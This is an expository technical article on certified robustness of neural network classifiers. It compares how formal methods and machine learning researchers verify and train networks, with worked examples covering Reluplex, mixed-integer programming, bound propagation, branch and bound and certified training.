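# Formal methods and machine learning approaches to certified robustness: two communities and their standards of proof

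## The shared question and the two research communities

Certified robustness is an area of computer science concerned with proving that small changes to an input cannot change the class that a neural network assigns to it. For example, if a network in a car labels a camera image "stop sign", the label should stay the same under any change in the pixel values too slight for a person to notice. Two groups of researchers try to prove this. One comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic and mathematics to prove properties of hardware and software. The other comes from machine learning, the field that builds and trains the networks. They work on the same question, often with the same mathematics, but the two communities developed around different conferences and expect different things from an answer.

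### Classifiers, margins and local robustness

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, for instance the pixel values of an image, and returns one of k classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class, f₁(x) to fₖ(x), and returning the class with the highest score. The computation runs through layers of units, or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

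ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It has two states, active and inactive, and is linear in each. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and this number causes most of the difficulty in certifying robustness.

The margin at x is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)

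The network classifies x correctly as long as m(x) stays positive. (Some authors subtract the other way round, so that a positive value means an error.)

Many papers use the L∞ norm to define which changes to the input count as small. This norm measures the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any single coordinate, so the perturbation ball of radius ε around x contains every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i. In an image, each pixel's value may change by up to ε, independently of the others. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024), part of a course on trustworthy machine learning, uses a picture of a car and a radius of 8/255, or eight steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

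Local robustness is the property that every input in the ball receives the same class as x. Where the network classifies x correctly, that comes to

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: m(x′) > 0

or, put differently, the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is above zero. The definition concerns one input at a time. It also leaves room for a network that is robust and wrong, if every point in the ball gets the same incorrect class.

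### A running example

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong. Let class A have the constant score 1.5 and class B the score ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Let the chosen input be 0, with A as its correct class, and let the radius be 1. The margin is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

If x is at least 0, the second ReLU is zero and the margin is 1.5 − x. If x is at most 0, the first ReLU is zero and the margin is 1.5 + x. The true minimum is therefore 0.5, at both ends of the interval, so the network is locally robust at 0 with radius 1.

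Some authors use a different formula, calling a network robust if a change of at most ε in the input moves the output scores by at most some small δ (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). In the example, the score of class B rises from 0 to 1 between the centre and the edge, so this condition fails for every δ below 1 even though the class never changes. Near a border between classes, the condition can hold even though the class changes, because a small change in the scores can change which one is highest. Most work on certification uses the class-based formula.

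### Finding no counterexample and proving there is none

Suppose someone tests the example at three points and finds a margin of 1.5 at x = 0, 1.2 at x = 0.3 and 0.7 at x = −0.8. All three margins are positive, but they show only that the minimum is at most 0.7. The argument by cases above covers every point in the interval and gives a lower bound on the minimum.

The difference matters when the property is false. If the constant is 0.99 instead of 1.5, counterexamples exist only where |x| is at least 0.99, which is one percent of the interval. A hundred random test points will miss that region with a probability of about 37 percent. An adversarial attack, meaning a heuristic search for a counterexample, does better by following the slope of the margin downhill. From 0.3, it would move right and reach the region in a few steps. But if it started exactly at 0, where common software sets the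 slope of a ReLU to zero, it would not move.

The gap widens with more inputs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, they found changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that made it misclassify every training image. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5 percent of the images. Anyone who had tested the network only with random noise would have thought it very robust.

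Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". They insist that a verifier must prove that no counterexample can exist, rather than just report that it found none. A proof attempt can also fail because the method is too crude, even when there is no counterexample, so a verifier needs a third answer, "unknown", besides "proved" and "violated".

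### Formal methods: does this network have this property?

Formal methods for software go back to the work of Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur in the late 1960s. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) say that all such methods must be sound, meaning that anything a tool establishes about a program is true. Aircraft makers already rely on such tools, including Astrée, which checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors.

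Researchers in this tradition see a neural network as one more program, and in some ways a simple one, because it has no loops. The Pennsylvania lecture presents it this way. The verifier is given a network and a property. The property has a precondition, that the input lies in the ball, and a postcondition, that the score for "car" is the highest. The verifier must either prove that the network satisfies the property or produce a counterexample.

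Like other computer scientists, formal methods researchers publish much of their main work at refereed conferences. Theirs include the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV), Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems (TACAS), and the Symposium on Principles of Programming Languages (POPL). Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation at POPL in 1977. Many neural network verifiers are now based on this theory of safe approximation.

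Neural networks reached CAV with *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010), which studied a network with three hidden neurons that predicted the position of an industrial robot's arm, along one axis, from its six joint angles. The 141 training examples all lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and Pulina and Tacchella asked whether the output could ever leave that range. Their tool found an input that took the output beyond 0.55 metres, and the tightest range it proved was 0.575 metres either way, about 64 percent wider than intended. The network's estimated error was 2.4 centimetres, which they say would normally count as very satisfactory. The property they checked concerns the output range rather than local robustness, but both properties require the output to meet a condition for every input in a set.

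Urban and Miné call this the first formal verification method for neural networks. Bunel and colleagues credit an earlier method by Zakrzewski, also for networks with one hidden layer. Progress was slow, and for some years dedicated tools could handle only networks with 10 or 20 hidden units.

Two papers at CAV in 2017 made it possible to verify larger networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method of linear programming to handle ReLUs. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and were candidates to replace a 2-gigabyte lookup table, so it mattered in practice whether they could ever give a dangerous answer. For one property, the solver found an input on which a network disagreed with the table. Katz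 and colleagues also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The Reluplex paper reports tests of local robustness on one network, at five inputs and five radii. At the first input, Reluplex found counterexamples for radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that none exist for 0.025 and 0.01. At the fifth input, it proved robustness at every radius, but the time grew from 6 seconds at 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1. Each input had five coordinates, compared with 784 for an MNIST image.

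The other paper, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), dealt with image classifiers, which have no formal specification in the usual sense because the standard they should meet is human perception. Huang and colleagues therefore let the user mark out a region around an image in which everything must have the same class, and checked that single decision. Their tool reduces the region to finitely many points and searches them exhaustively. Katz and colleagues objected that such a proof holds only if those points represent the infinitely many others. Huang and colleagues had stated this assumption openly and argued that it suits images, whose pixels take discrete values. The exchange is typical of the field in that both sides wanted a proof but disagreed about exactly what had been proved.

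### Machine learning: how can one obtain a network that resists attack?

The main conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, abbreviated NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). In this community, the problem began with the surprising discovery that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make networks that seemed to work misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They produced one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and many of these inputs also fooled other networks trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from that observation.

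Szegedy and colleagues then treated the network's weakness as a reason to train a different network. They fed adversarial examples back into training and brought a small network's test error on MNIST below 1.2 percent, compared with 1.6 percent with a standard technique alone.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, describe an "arms race" in which researchers show that a defence works against every known attack, and then a stronger attack defeats it. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, recall that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to a recent ICLR before the review period ended. Both papers conclude that only a guarantee against all attacks within a stated class will end the arms race. Both use bounded changes to each pixel as that class,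 which Raghunathan and colleagues describe as a common proxy for "imperceptible", a term that is hard to define formally.

This much matches the formal methods position, but Raghunathan and colleagues want the guarantee for use in training. Training needs a quantity to minimize, and they argue that attacks supply the wrong one. An attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss, so training against it may favor networks on which that attack happens to fail. A guaranteed upper bound can only overestimate the loss, so networks with a loose bound look worse than they are, and training steers away from them. An exact verifier would be better than either, but they report that exact methods could take several hours on a single example, even for networks with a few hundred hidden units, and training would have to repeat that computation many times.

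Raghunathan and colleagues therefore gave up exactness and derived a bound that was faster to compute for networks with one hidden layer, then trained the network and the bound together. Their MNIST network had an ordinary test error of 4.2 percent, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35 percent. Wong and Kolter (ICML 2018) used a different relaxation that also covers deeper, convolutional networks, and proved a bound of 5.8 percent under the same attacks. They attributed the improvement mostly to the larger networks their method allows. On the small networks that Raghunathan and colleagues had used, Wong and Kolter's training gave a lower proven error but a higher ordinary error.

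Unlike Reluplex's results, these percentages describe a whole test set and a network trained so that the proof would succeed. The network may be robust on some of the images in the 35 percent, with a bound too loose to prove it. A researcher trying to build a better network can tolerate this, since a later method may shrink the figure. The figure is of little help to an engineer who has to approve a particular network that somebody else trained.

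### How separate are they?

Some researchers in the two groups think the groups hardly talk to each other. Caterina Urban, a formal methods researcher at the French institute Inria, gave a keynote titled *Abstract Domains for Machine Learning Verification* in October 2024 at NSAD, a workshop on abstract domains. In the abstract, she writes that much of the formal methods research on machine learning has had "minimal dialogue" with the machine learning community, where it "often goes underappreciated" (Urban, 2024). She proposed looking for ways to make formal methods more appealing to that community.

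Cordeiro and colleagues, who include Guy Katz of Reluplex, trace the divide between programming language and machine learning research, which they describe as "still awaiting resolution", to the traditional view of machine learning. On that view, machine learning is for problems where examples exist but nobody can write down the algorithm, so a network is a program that emerges from data without human direction. They argue that local robustness shows what is wrong with this view. The property concerns all the inputs near an example, including those in no data set, so a network cannot learn it from data alone and somebody has to specify it. They also report that researchers who train for a property and researchers who verify it often write the property down separately, and that the two versions do not always match, even for something as simple as robustness.

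Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, repeats the statement about the divide almost word for word, but she is one of the eleven who made it, so this is hardly independent confirmation. She adds a reason for each community to engage with the other's work. Machine learning cannot avoid needing specifications, and systems that combine software, networks and physical machinery are, in her phrase, "the next holy grail for formal verification".

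All this testimony comes from people in formal methods and programming languages. It is good evidence that they feel overlooked, but weaker evidence that machine learning researchers did not know their work. Wong and Kolter, for example, discuss Reluplex and related methods but set them aside, saying they take too much computation. The division that Cordeiro and colleagues make also does not exactly match the two communities, since their verification camp includes α,β-CROWN, whose developers published its main algorithms at machine learning conferences.

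The early papers already combined methods from both communities. Pulina and Tacchella verified their robot network, then retrained it on inputs the verifier had flagged as suspicious, which reduced the provable range from 0.575 to 0.45 metres. Wong and Kolter replaced each ReLU with a set of linear inequalities and acknowledged that Rüdiger Ehlers had used the same set in Planet, a verifier from the formal methods community.

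The clearest case is a 2018 NeurIPS paper in which Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, both built as logic solvers, are special cases of branch and bound, a standard optimization technique that splits a problem into cases until bounds settle each one. This view made the solvers' parts interchangeable, and better choices of bounds and splits made verification almost 100 times faster. Bunel and colleagues credit the optimization, verification and machine learning communities with the ideas they combined. They also assembled a shared set of test problems and ran what they describe as the first experimental comparison of the existing methods. Bunel, Lu and colleagues published a longer journal version, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, in 2019.

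Also in 2018, the machine learning researchers who produced the 35 percent certificate took up the formal methods question. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) noted that earlier relaxations gave loose bounds on any network not trained against them. Their new relaxation gave meaningful guarantees for three "foreign" networks, meaning networks trained without regard to it.

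## Soundness and completeness in verification algorithms

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can answer "proved" although a counterexample exists, or it can fail to answer "proved" although none exists. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the two corresponding virtues as follows:

- Sound: if the verifier answers "proved", the property is true.
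- Complete: if the property is true, the verifier answers "proved".

Completeness usually carries the proviso "given enough time". All the guarantees below also assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, which computers only approximate.

### Extreme cases and rival definitions

A program that returns "unknown" for every query is useless but sound, because it never wrongly returns "proved". Always returning "proved" makes a program complete, but it is also useless because it is wrong about every network that is not robust.

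An adversarial attack becomes a verifier if it reports "proved" whenever its search finds nothing. Szász and colleagues point out that this verifier is complete, because the attack cannot find a counterexample when none exists. But it is not sound. In the running example with class A's score lowered to 0.99, the attack that gets stuck at 0 would report "proved" although counterexamples exist. The same attack becomes sound if it reports "unknown" after a failed search.

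Since either property is trivial to achieve alone, most designers require soundness and then try to get as close to completeness as is practical. The University of Pennsylvania lecture lists the same goals and describes a verifier that is neither sound nor complete as "random guessing".

Other papers define soundness and completeness differently. The two conditions above concern only the answer "proved", so a verifier could meet both and still answer "unknown" for every false property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) rules this out by requiring a sound verifier to produce only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete one to produce a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. In the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a verifier either accepts or rejects, and it is complete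 if it raises no false alarms, so an "unknown" has to count as a rejection.

Bunel and colleagues' usage differs more. In their journal paper, an "unsound" algorithm can disprove only some of the false properties, and an "incomplete" one can prove only some of the true properties. An attack that reports only genuine counterexamples is therefore unsound in their sense, but sound by the definition of Szász and colleagues, who mention the discrepancy.

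### Why completeness is possible, and why it is expensive

For ordinary programs, no automatic tool can be both sound and complete. Urban and Miné trace this to Rice's theorem, which implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Designers have to give up full automation, limit which programs the tool handles, or give up completeness.

A ReLU network is easier to verify because it has no loops and only finitely many combinations of active and inactive units. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and searching for a counterexample becomes a linear program, which minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities and can be solved quickly. Solving one for every combination would give a sound and complete verifier. For the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 ReLUs each, that would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ linear programs, which is too many to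 solve in practice.

Completeness depends on being able to describe the network exactly. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) makes it conditional on whether linear arithmetic can express every function in the network. Linear arithmetic can express a ReLU, by splitting it into cases, but not a smooth curve such as the sigmoid.

The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues makes it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid exponential running time on every network. Their problem is to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. This problem is in NP because running the network on a proposed input shows whether it satisfies the constraints. To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they translate 3-SAT into it. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true or false values that make every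 clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or".

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that the negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. With n clauses, the values of y add up to n exactly when every clause is true.

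The remaining difficulty is that a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add a pair of ReLUs per variable, meant to keep it close to 0 or 1. The formula they print does not do this, since its output stays within the permitted range for every x from 0 to 1, but a different expression does work. ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) is the distance of x from ½, and on this interval it reaches ½ only at 0 and 1. Subtracting ½ from this expression for each variable and adding the results to the sum of the y values gives a total that can reach n only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

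This becomes a local robustness problem if class A has the constant score n, class B has the total just described as its score, and the verifier checks a radius of ½ around the input with ½ in every coordinate. The network is robust there exactly when the clauses have no solution. So a verifier that was sound, complete and fast on every network would also quickly solve 3-SAT and therefore every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

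The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues compare network verification with solving logical formulas, where solvers often perform reasonably in practice despite the same theoretical obstacle. A verifier's performance in practice depends on how many of the 2ⁿ combinations it can avoid checking.

### Reluplex

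Reluplex searches for a counterexample and proves the property if it shows that none can exist. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The weighted sums, the limits on the network's input and the condition that the property fails are all linear, so the link between each ReLU's two variables is the only nonlinear part of the problem.

The simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, handles the linear part by assigning a value to every variable and repeatedly changing those outside their limits. Reluplex also checks whether each ReLU's input and output variables are consistent. If they are not, it changes one to make them consistent, then corrects any variables this pushes outside their limits. These repairs could go on forever, so when a ReLU has needed too many (five, in the experiments), the algorithm splits the problem into two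 cases, one where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. Reluplex has proved the property once every case ends in a contradiction.

The worked example in the Reluplex paper happens to use the same two ReLUs as class B in the running example. It asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1, which amounts to looking for a counterexample when class A scores only 0.5. The search goes like this:

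1. All values start at 0, so the output is too low, and the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs, so the first ReLU's output has to rise to 0.5.
3. That ReLU's input is still 0, which does not match, so it rises to 0.5 too.
4. The ReLU's input equals x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, which matches its output of 0.

The algorithm stops with x = 0.5, without having split anything.

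With class A back at 1.5, a counterexample would need the two ReLU outputs to add up to at least 1.5. The linear part alone allows this, for instance with outputs of 1 and 0.5, but no repair can make both ReLUs match, so the algorithm eventually splits on the first one. In each case, one ReLU is zero and the other is at most 1, so their sum can't reach 1.5 and the network is robust.

A single split settled both ReLUs here, and something similar happens in larger networks. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs tightened the limits enough to fix all the others. They also tested Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the other solvers, the commercial optimizer Gurobi, solved three.

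Harder properties took much longer. One property limits the network's score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, using about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours in total. It timed out on the other four.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translate the whole verification problem into one and pass it to an existing solver. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z is known to lie between l and u, with l below zero and u above. They add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and require

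y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The inequalities force y to equal z when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. So a records the state of the ReLU, and the solver can treat everything else as linear. The running example needs two such variables. Of the four combinations, the two in which both ReLUs have the same state allow only x = 0, where the margin is 1.5. The other two give a minimum of 0.5, which is the correct answer.

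Only undecided ReLUs need a variable of this kind, because a unit is always active if l is at least 0 and always inactive if u is at most 0. Tighter limits l and u can therefore reduce the number of variables. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits by a fast method, then solve linear programs for better ones only where a ReLU is still undecided. They also compute the limits over the perturbation ball instead of over all possible images. Without this restriction, the mean time per image for one MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, and the mean number of cases the solver explored rose from about 2 to 650.

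With these improvements, their verifier found nearest adversarial examples 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex and handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier and a radius of 0.1, it resolved every test image, finding an adversarial example for 4.38 percent and proving robustness for the rest. Urban and Miné also highlight the finding that running time depends much more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the total number.

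### Bound propagation

Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. Its simplest form keeps one interval per neuron. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each incoming interval with a positive weight and the upper end of each with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends.

In the running example, x lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the lower limit on the margin is

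1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5

This bound is below zero, so it proves nothing, although the true minimum is 0.5. The calculation allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once because the intervals do not preserve the relationship between them. The first ReLU equals 1 only at x = 1, and the second only at x = −1.

A linear relaxation keeps that connection. It replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below:

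αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the running example, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when the two bounds are added, leaving 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which proves the network robust without any split.

For a deeper network, the calculation runs backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every ReLU by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight, until the bound is a linear function a·x + c of the input. The minimum of that function over an L∞ ball around x₀ has a simple formula:

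a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … )

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) calls its version CROWN. CROWN also covers smooth functions such as the sigmoid, and it took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which uses the same upper line for a ReLU. For the lower line, DeepPoly sets α to 0 if u is at most −l, and to 1 otherwise.

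The upper line predates both. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used it in the verifier Planet, together with the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The three inequalities enclose a triangle around the ReLU's graph. Tjeng and colleagues note that their encoding becomes the same triangle if the variable a can take any value between 0 and 1.

Bunel and colleagues compare the triangle with the relaxation inside Reluplex, which has the same two lower conditions but only the constant u as its upper limit. On the running example that constant gives −0.5, no better than intervals, which is why Reluplex had to split. They illustrate Planet with a very similar network, whose output is −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) for inputs between −2 and 2. Planet proves that the output stays above −5 before its search even begins. (They print its lower bound as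 −3, which must be a slip, since the output at (2, 2) is −4. The triangle gives −4, and that is enough.)

### Branch and bound

Linear relaxations are often too loose to prove that a robust network is robust. In a version of the running example with two inputs, both between −1 and 1, class A has the constant score 2.5 and class B has the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Class B never scores more than 2, so the smallest margin is 0.5 and class A always scores higher. Intervals give a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin and the linear relaxation gives −0.5, so neither method can prove this.

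Branch and bound splits the problem and computes a new bound for each part:

| Case | Upper bound on class B's score | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2, at most 3 | −0.5 | split the first ReLU |
| First ReLU inactive | (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, at most 2 | 0.5 | proved |
| First ReLU active | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, at most 3 | −0.5 | split the second ReLU |
| First active, second inactive | x₁ + x₂, at most 2 | 0.5 | proved |
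| Both active | 2x₁, at most 2 | 0.5 | proved |

The last bound in each branch is positive, so the network is robust. The proof took three final cases instead of four because the first branch needed no second split. In a large network, each branch proved early can remove an enormous number of combinations. If the algorithm finds an input with a negative margin, it can stop and report a counterexample.

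Even intervals are enough for the original one-input example if the algorithm first splits on the sign of x. Only one ReLU can then be positive in each half, so the bound is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in both halves.

The designer of a branch-and-bound verifier has to choose how to compute bounds, what to split and which case to look at next. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting the range of an input works very well for small problems with few inputs but badly for images. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) likewise reports that splitting ReLUs is far more efficient when there are many inputs.

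Early verifiers of this type solved a linear program for every case. Bound propagation needs much less computation and runs well on graphics processors, but in its basic form it cannot use the constraints that a split adds. If a case assumes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, for example, the method still computes its bounds over the whole input ball. This makes the bounds looser than necessary and can prevent the algorithm from detecting that a case is empty, which makes the verifier as a whole incomplete.

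Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem with Lagrange multipliers. If a case assumes z ≥ 0, they subtract βz from the function being bounded, where β is any non-negative number. Wherever z ≥ 0, the subtraction cannot raise the function, so a lower bound on the new function is also valid for the old one. For example, the minimum of x between −1 and 1 is −1. For the case x ≥ 0, subtracting x (β = 1) leaves 0, the correct minimum for that case. Every permitted β gives a sound bound, so the program can search for a good one by gradient ascent, the same kind of method that trains networks. Wang and colleagues report speeds up to 1,000 times those of branch and bound with linear programs.

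Their method is at the centre of α,β-CROWN. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the program tunes in the same way. According to its developers' current description, printed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the verifier combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, adds inequalities called cutting planes to tighten the bounds, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

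### How much is an "unknown" worth?

The case for completeness is that an "unknown" result reflects a limit of the method and does not show whether the network is robust. In the two-input example, the linear relaxation returns "unknown" both when class A scores 2.5 and the network is robust, and when class A scores 1.5 and it is not. A user who sees only the results cannot distinguish the two networks. Bunel and colleagues excluded incomplete methods from the comparison in the conference version of their paper because such methods "do not provide formal guarantees". That is too harsh, since a positive lower bound is as good a proof as any other. The journal version calls these methods incomplete instead.

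Not all formal methods researchers demand completeness. Astrée, which checks aircraft software, is incomplete, and Urban and Miné treat its occasional false alarms as something people must check by other means. This works for ordinary code because an engineer can read the line that caused the alarm. Katz and colleagues consider manual reasoning about large networks impossible because humans cannot make sense of the networks' structure. An alarm about a network is therefore harder to clear than one about a program, and I think this is the best reason to want more completeness in network verification than Astrée gives aircraft engineers.

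Completeness is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it assumes unlimited time. As Tjeng and colleagues observe, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Reluplex, for example, did not finish on four ACAS Xu networks. The practical advantage of a complete verifier is that running it longer can settle more cases, whereas the interval bound on the running example stays at −0.5 regardless of running time.

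Machine learning researchers respond differently, by changing the network. If a fast bound fails to certify one network, they can train another on which it succeeds, using the bound as part of the training loss. A fast bound is then enough, even if it fails on some robust networks, but only for people who control the training.

Complete verifiers are useful even to people who control the training. Some test images resist every attack, but the fast bound cannot certify them. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier can decide whether the network is robust on these images, which allows fairer comparisons between training methods. Without one, it is hard to know whether a network scores well because it is more robust or because the bound happens to suit it. Training can also make complete verification easier. The MNIST network in their 3.5-second test was trained with Wong and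 Kolter's method, and for at least half of the images the solver did not have to explore any cases.

### The same algorithms in both communities

Bound propagation developed in both communities at about the same time. On the formal methods side, *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation to local robustness, which Urban and Miné describe as the first use of the technique to verify neural networks. The same group at ETH Zurich then published at both machine learning and programming languages conferences. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented the verifier DeepZ at NeurIPS, and DeepPoly followed at POPL in January 2019. A publication list in Singh's talk *Safe and Robust Deep Learning* also includes papers at ICML and ICLR.

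Zhang and colleagues, who are machine learning researchers, presented CROWN at NeurIPS in 2018. They developed it from Fast-Lin, an earlier method that required the upper and lower lines bounding a ReLU to have the same slope. For ReLU networks, CROWN and DeepPoly do almost the same calculation, although Singh and colleagues call DeepPoly an "abstract domain" and Zhang and colleagues write of "certified lower bounds".

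The two communities also borrowed ideas from each other. Bunel and colleagues took the bound that Wong and Kolter had designed for training and used it to decide which input to split. α,β-CROWN now combines linear bounds from machine learning with the case splits on ReLUs used in Reluplex and Planet.

The aims differ more than the algorithms do. Katz and colleagues wanted a yes or no on whether particular aircraft networks had particular properties, and used days of computing time to get it. Zhang and colleagues wanted the largest radius they could certify quickly around an image. They counted CROWN's radii, which were up to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin's, as progress, even though the true radius might be larger still.

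## Training networks so that they can be certified

Instead of looking for a better proof, certified training changes the network until a cheap proof method, usually an incomplete one, succeeds.

In the running example, interval bounds failed because they allowed both ReLUs to equal 1 at once. Suppose that training can adjust the weight w of the second ReLU, so that the margin is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(−x), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

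The original network has w = 1. For every w from 0 to 1, the true minimum is 0.5, but the interval bound is 0.5 − w. Lowering w therefore makes the network easier to certify without making it more robust at this input. The bound proves robustness once w falls below 0.5, and at w = 0 it equals the true minimum.

Setting w = 0 makes the proof easier but the network less expressive. The original network assigns class B to inputs above 1.5 or below −1.5. With w = 0, only inputs above 1.5 get class B, so if an input of −2 belongs to class B, the new network misclassifies it.

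With w = 1, class B's score is |x|. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that no ReLU network can compute |x| with exact interval bounds on every input interval. The paper shows that such networks do exist for functions that only rise or only fall, such as ReLU(x). It also cites a theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network approximates the function as closely as desired, with interval bounds that are equally close. A certifiable network that closely approximates |x| therefore exists, but training has to find it.

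### A loss built from bounds

Training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to lower a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct classes. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. With two classes it equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), which shrinks as the margin m grows. For a robust network, the quantity to minimize is the worst loss in each ball:

minimize over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

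Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit Madry and colleagues with this min-max formulation. Computing the inner maximum is as hard as exact verification, so training needs a substitute, which can lie on either side of the true value:

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

Adversarial training minimizes the loss at inputs found by an attack. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the ball of allowed inputs whenever a step leaves it. Certified training minimizes the verified loss, which is an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball. A bound propagation method computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over each wrong class, and these bounds replace the margins in the loss. This gives an upper bound because the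 loss falls as the margins rise. Minimizing it produces networks whose bounds are tight "by design", in the words of *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024).

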